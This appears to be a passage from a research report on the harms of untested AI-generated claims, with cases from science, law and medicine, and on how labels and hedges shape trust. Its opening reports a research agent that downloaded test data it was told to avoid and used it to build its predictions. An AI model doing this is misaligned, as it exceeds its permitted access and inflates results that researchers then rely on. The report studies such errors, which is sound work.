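Researchers who build on an unsupported result can lose all the work that follows from it. Queen and colleagues document two such cases in their own projects. In a protein project, the agent downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid and used it to build its predictions. An audit agent traced the download to one round of work, and the team went back to an earlier saved version and repeated the later rounds. In a study of immune cells, the agent grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes beginning with "CD" as related, which compromised that round's conclusion. The damage was limited to wasted work because the team found both errors before publication, after which other groups could have built on them too.

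Investors have lost money on technology that they wrongly believed others had validated. In January 2022, a jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, of defrauding investors. Holmes admitted in court that she had added the logos of two drug companies to reports praising the technology, and some investors had believed that Pfizer wrote one of these reports. The case involved no language model, and the mark of testing was false rather than missing, but it shows that investors act on such marks. It has been argued, but not yet shown, that AI-written plans or patents will mislead investors in the same way. Some patent drafters interviewed by Freilich and Ouellette already saw an advantage in investors' inability to tell predicted results from real ones.

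The best documented harm to patients from untested claims predates language models, as with the heart-rhythm drugs described earlier. At least one published case of such harm involves a chatbot.

In 2025, doctors in Seattle reported in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* that a man had replaced the table salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT, and had spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning. The doctors could not see his conversation, but when they asked an older version of ChatGPT a similar question, it suggested bromide as a substitute for chloride without a specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, but not in food, and the answer left out this limit. The dermatology study, by contrast, used written cases, so it gives a reason to expect harm to patients but does not show any.

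Engineers face the same problem when they use a tested component under new conditions. In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. Its guidance software came from the Ariane 4, where it had worked reliably. The official inquiry found that nobody had tested the guidance unit with the new rocket's trajectory, which produced a value too large for the software to handle. An AI summary that called the software "flight-proven" would have been accurate about the Ariane 4 but misleading about the Ariane 5. Such a summary could plausibly harm an engineering project, but none of the studies above documents a case.

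The clearest professional case with a language model comes from law. Kim and colleagues recall that in 2023 a lawyer submitted a brief containing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. This happened even though checking whether a court case exists is much easier than repeating an experiment.

### Missing labels and too many labels

Readers can also be too sceptical. In the dermatology study, doctors who found no supportive citation kept their own wrong answer over the system's correct one in 33 of 50 cases. Across all the disagreements in the table, doctors rejected a correct answer from the system 61 times and gave up their own correct answer 17 times. A study that counted only misplaced trust would miss the more common error, though which error matters more depends on the consequences.

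Readers could make the same mistake with labels for tested claims. A missing label may mean only that nobody has looked for the test, just as many of the numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program failed to certify were sound. A reader who discarded every unlabelled claim would lose tested results and might repeat experiments that others had already done.

Labelling only some of the untested claims as speculative creates a different risk, which is that readers may assume the system has checked the rest. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on automation that distinguishes following wrong advice from overlooking problems that an aid did not flag. The system would need a third label for claims whose status it has not established.

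Labels that appear everywhere may lose their effect. The same review notes that people often stop using an automated aid because of false alarms. Martin-Boyle and colleagues set a lenient threshold for flagging unsupported evidence in their interface, partly to avoid tiring users with warnings. A lenient threshold reduces false alarms but leaves more unsupported statements unflagged.

Readers may discount hedges that they see very often, though the evidence for this is indirect. When Rathi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to express its confidence, 59% of its expressions in Japanese were weak ones such as "I think", compared with about 4% in English. Bilingual readers were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, perhaps because Japanese speakers hedge so often, including out of politeness, that readers have learned to discount it. This finding compares two languages,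 so it does not prove that English readers would start to ignore an AI's warnings if it gave more of them.

Too many hedges can also discourage people from using a system. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again, and one complained that it was "very non-committal". Impersonal hedges did not have this effect, but they also did less to improve people's answers. A developer who chose wording by user satisfaction alone would therefore tend to choose impersonal hedges, even though they protected users less.

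Readers could trust labels more easily if they knew how often the labels were right. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) proposes that journals and conferences record, in machine-readable form, how authors used AI, and that developers of research tools disclose how well the tools perform and where they fail. It notes that shared benchmarks for the reliability of such tools do not yet exist. A record that AI helped with an analysis would not show whether anyone had tested the conclusion, so a claim would still need its own label.
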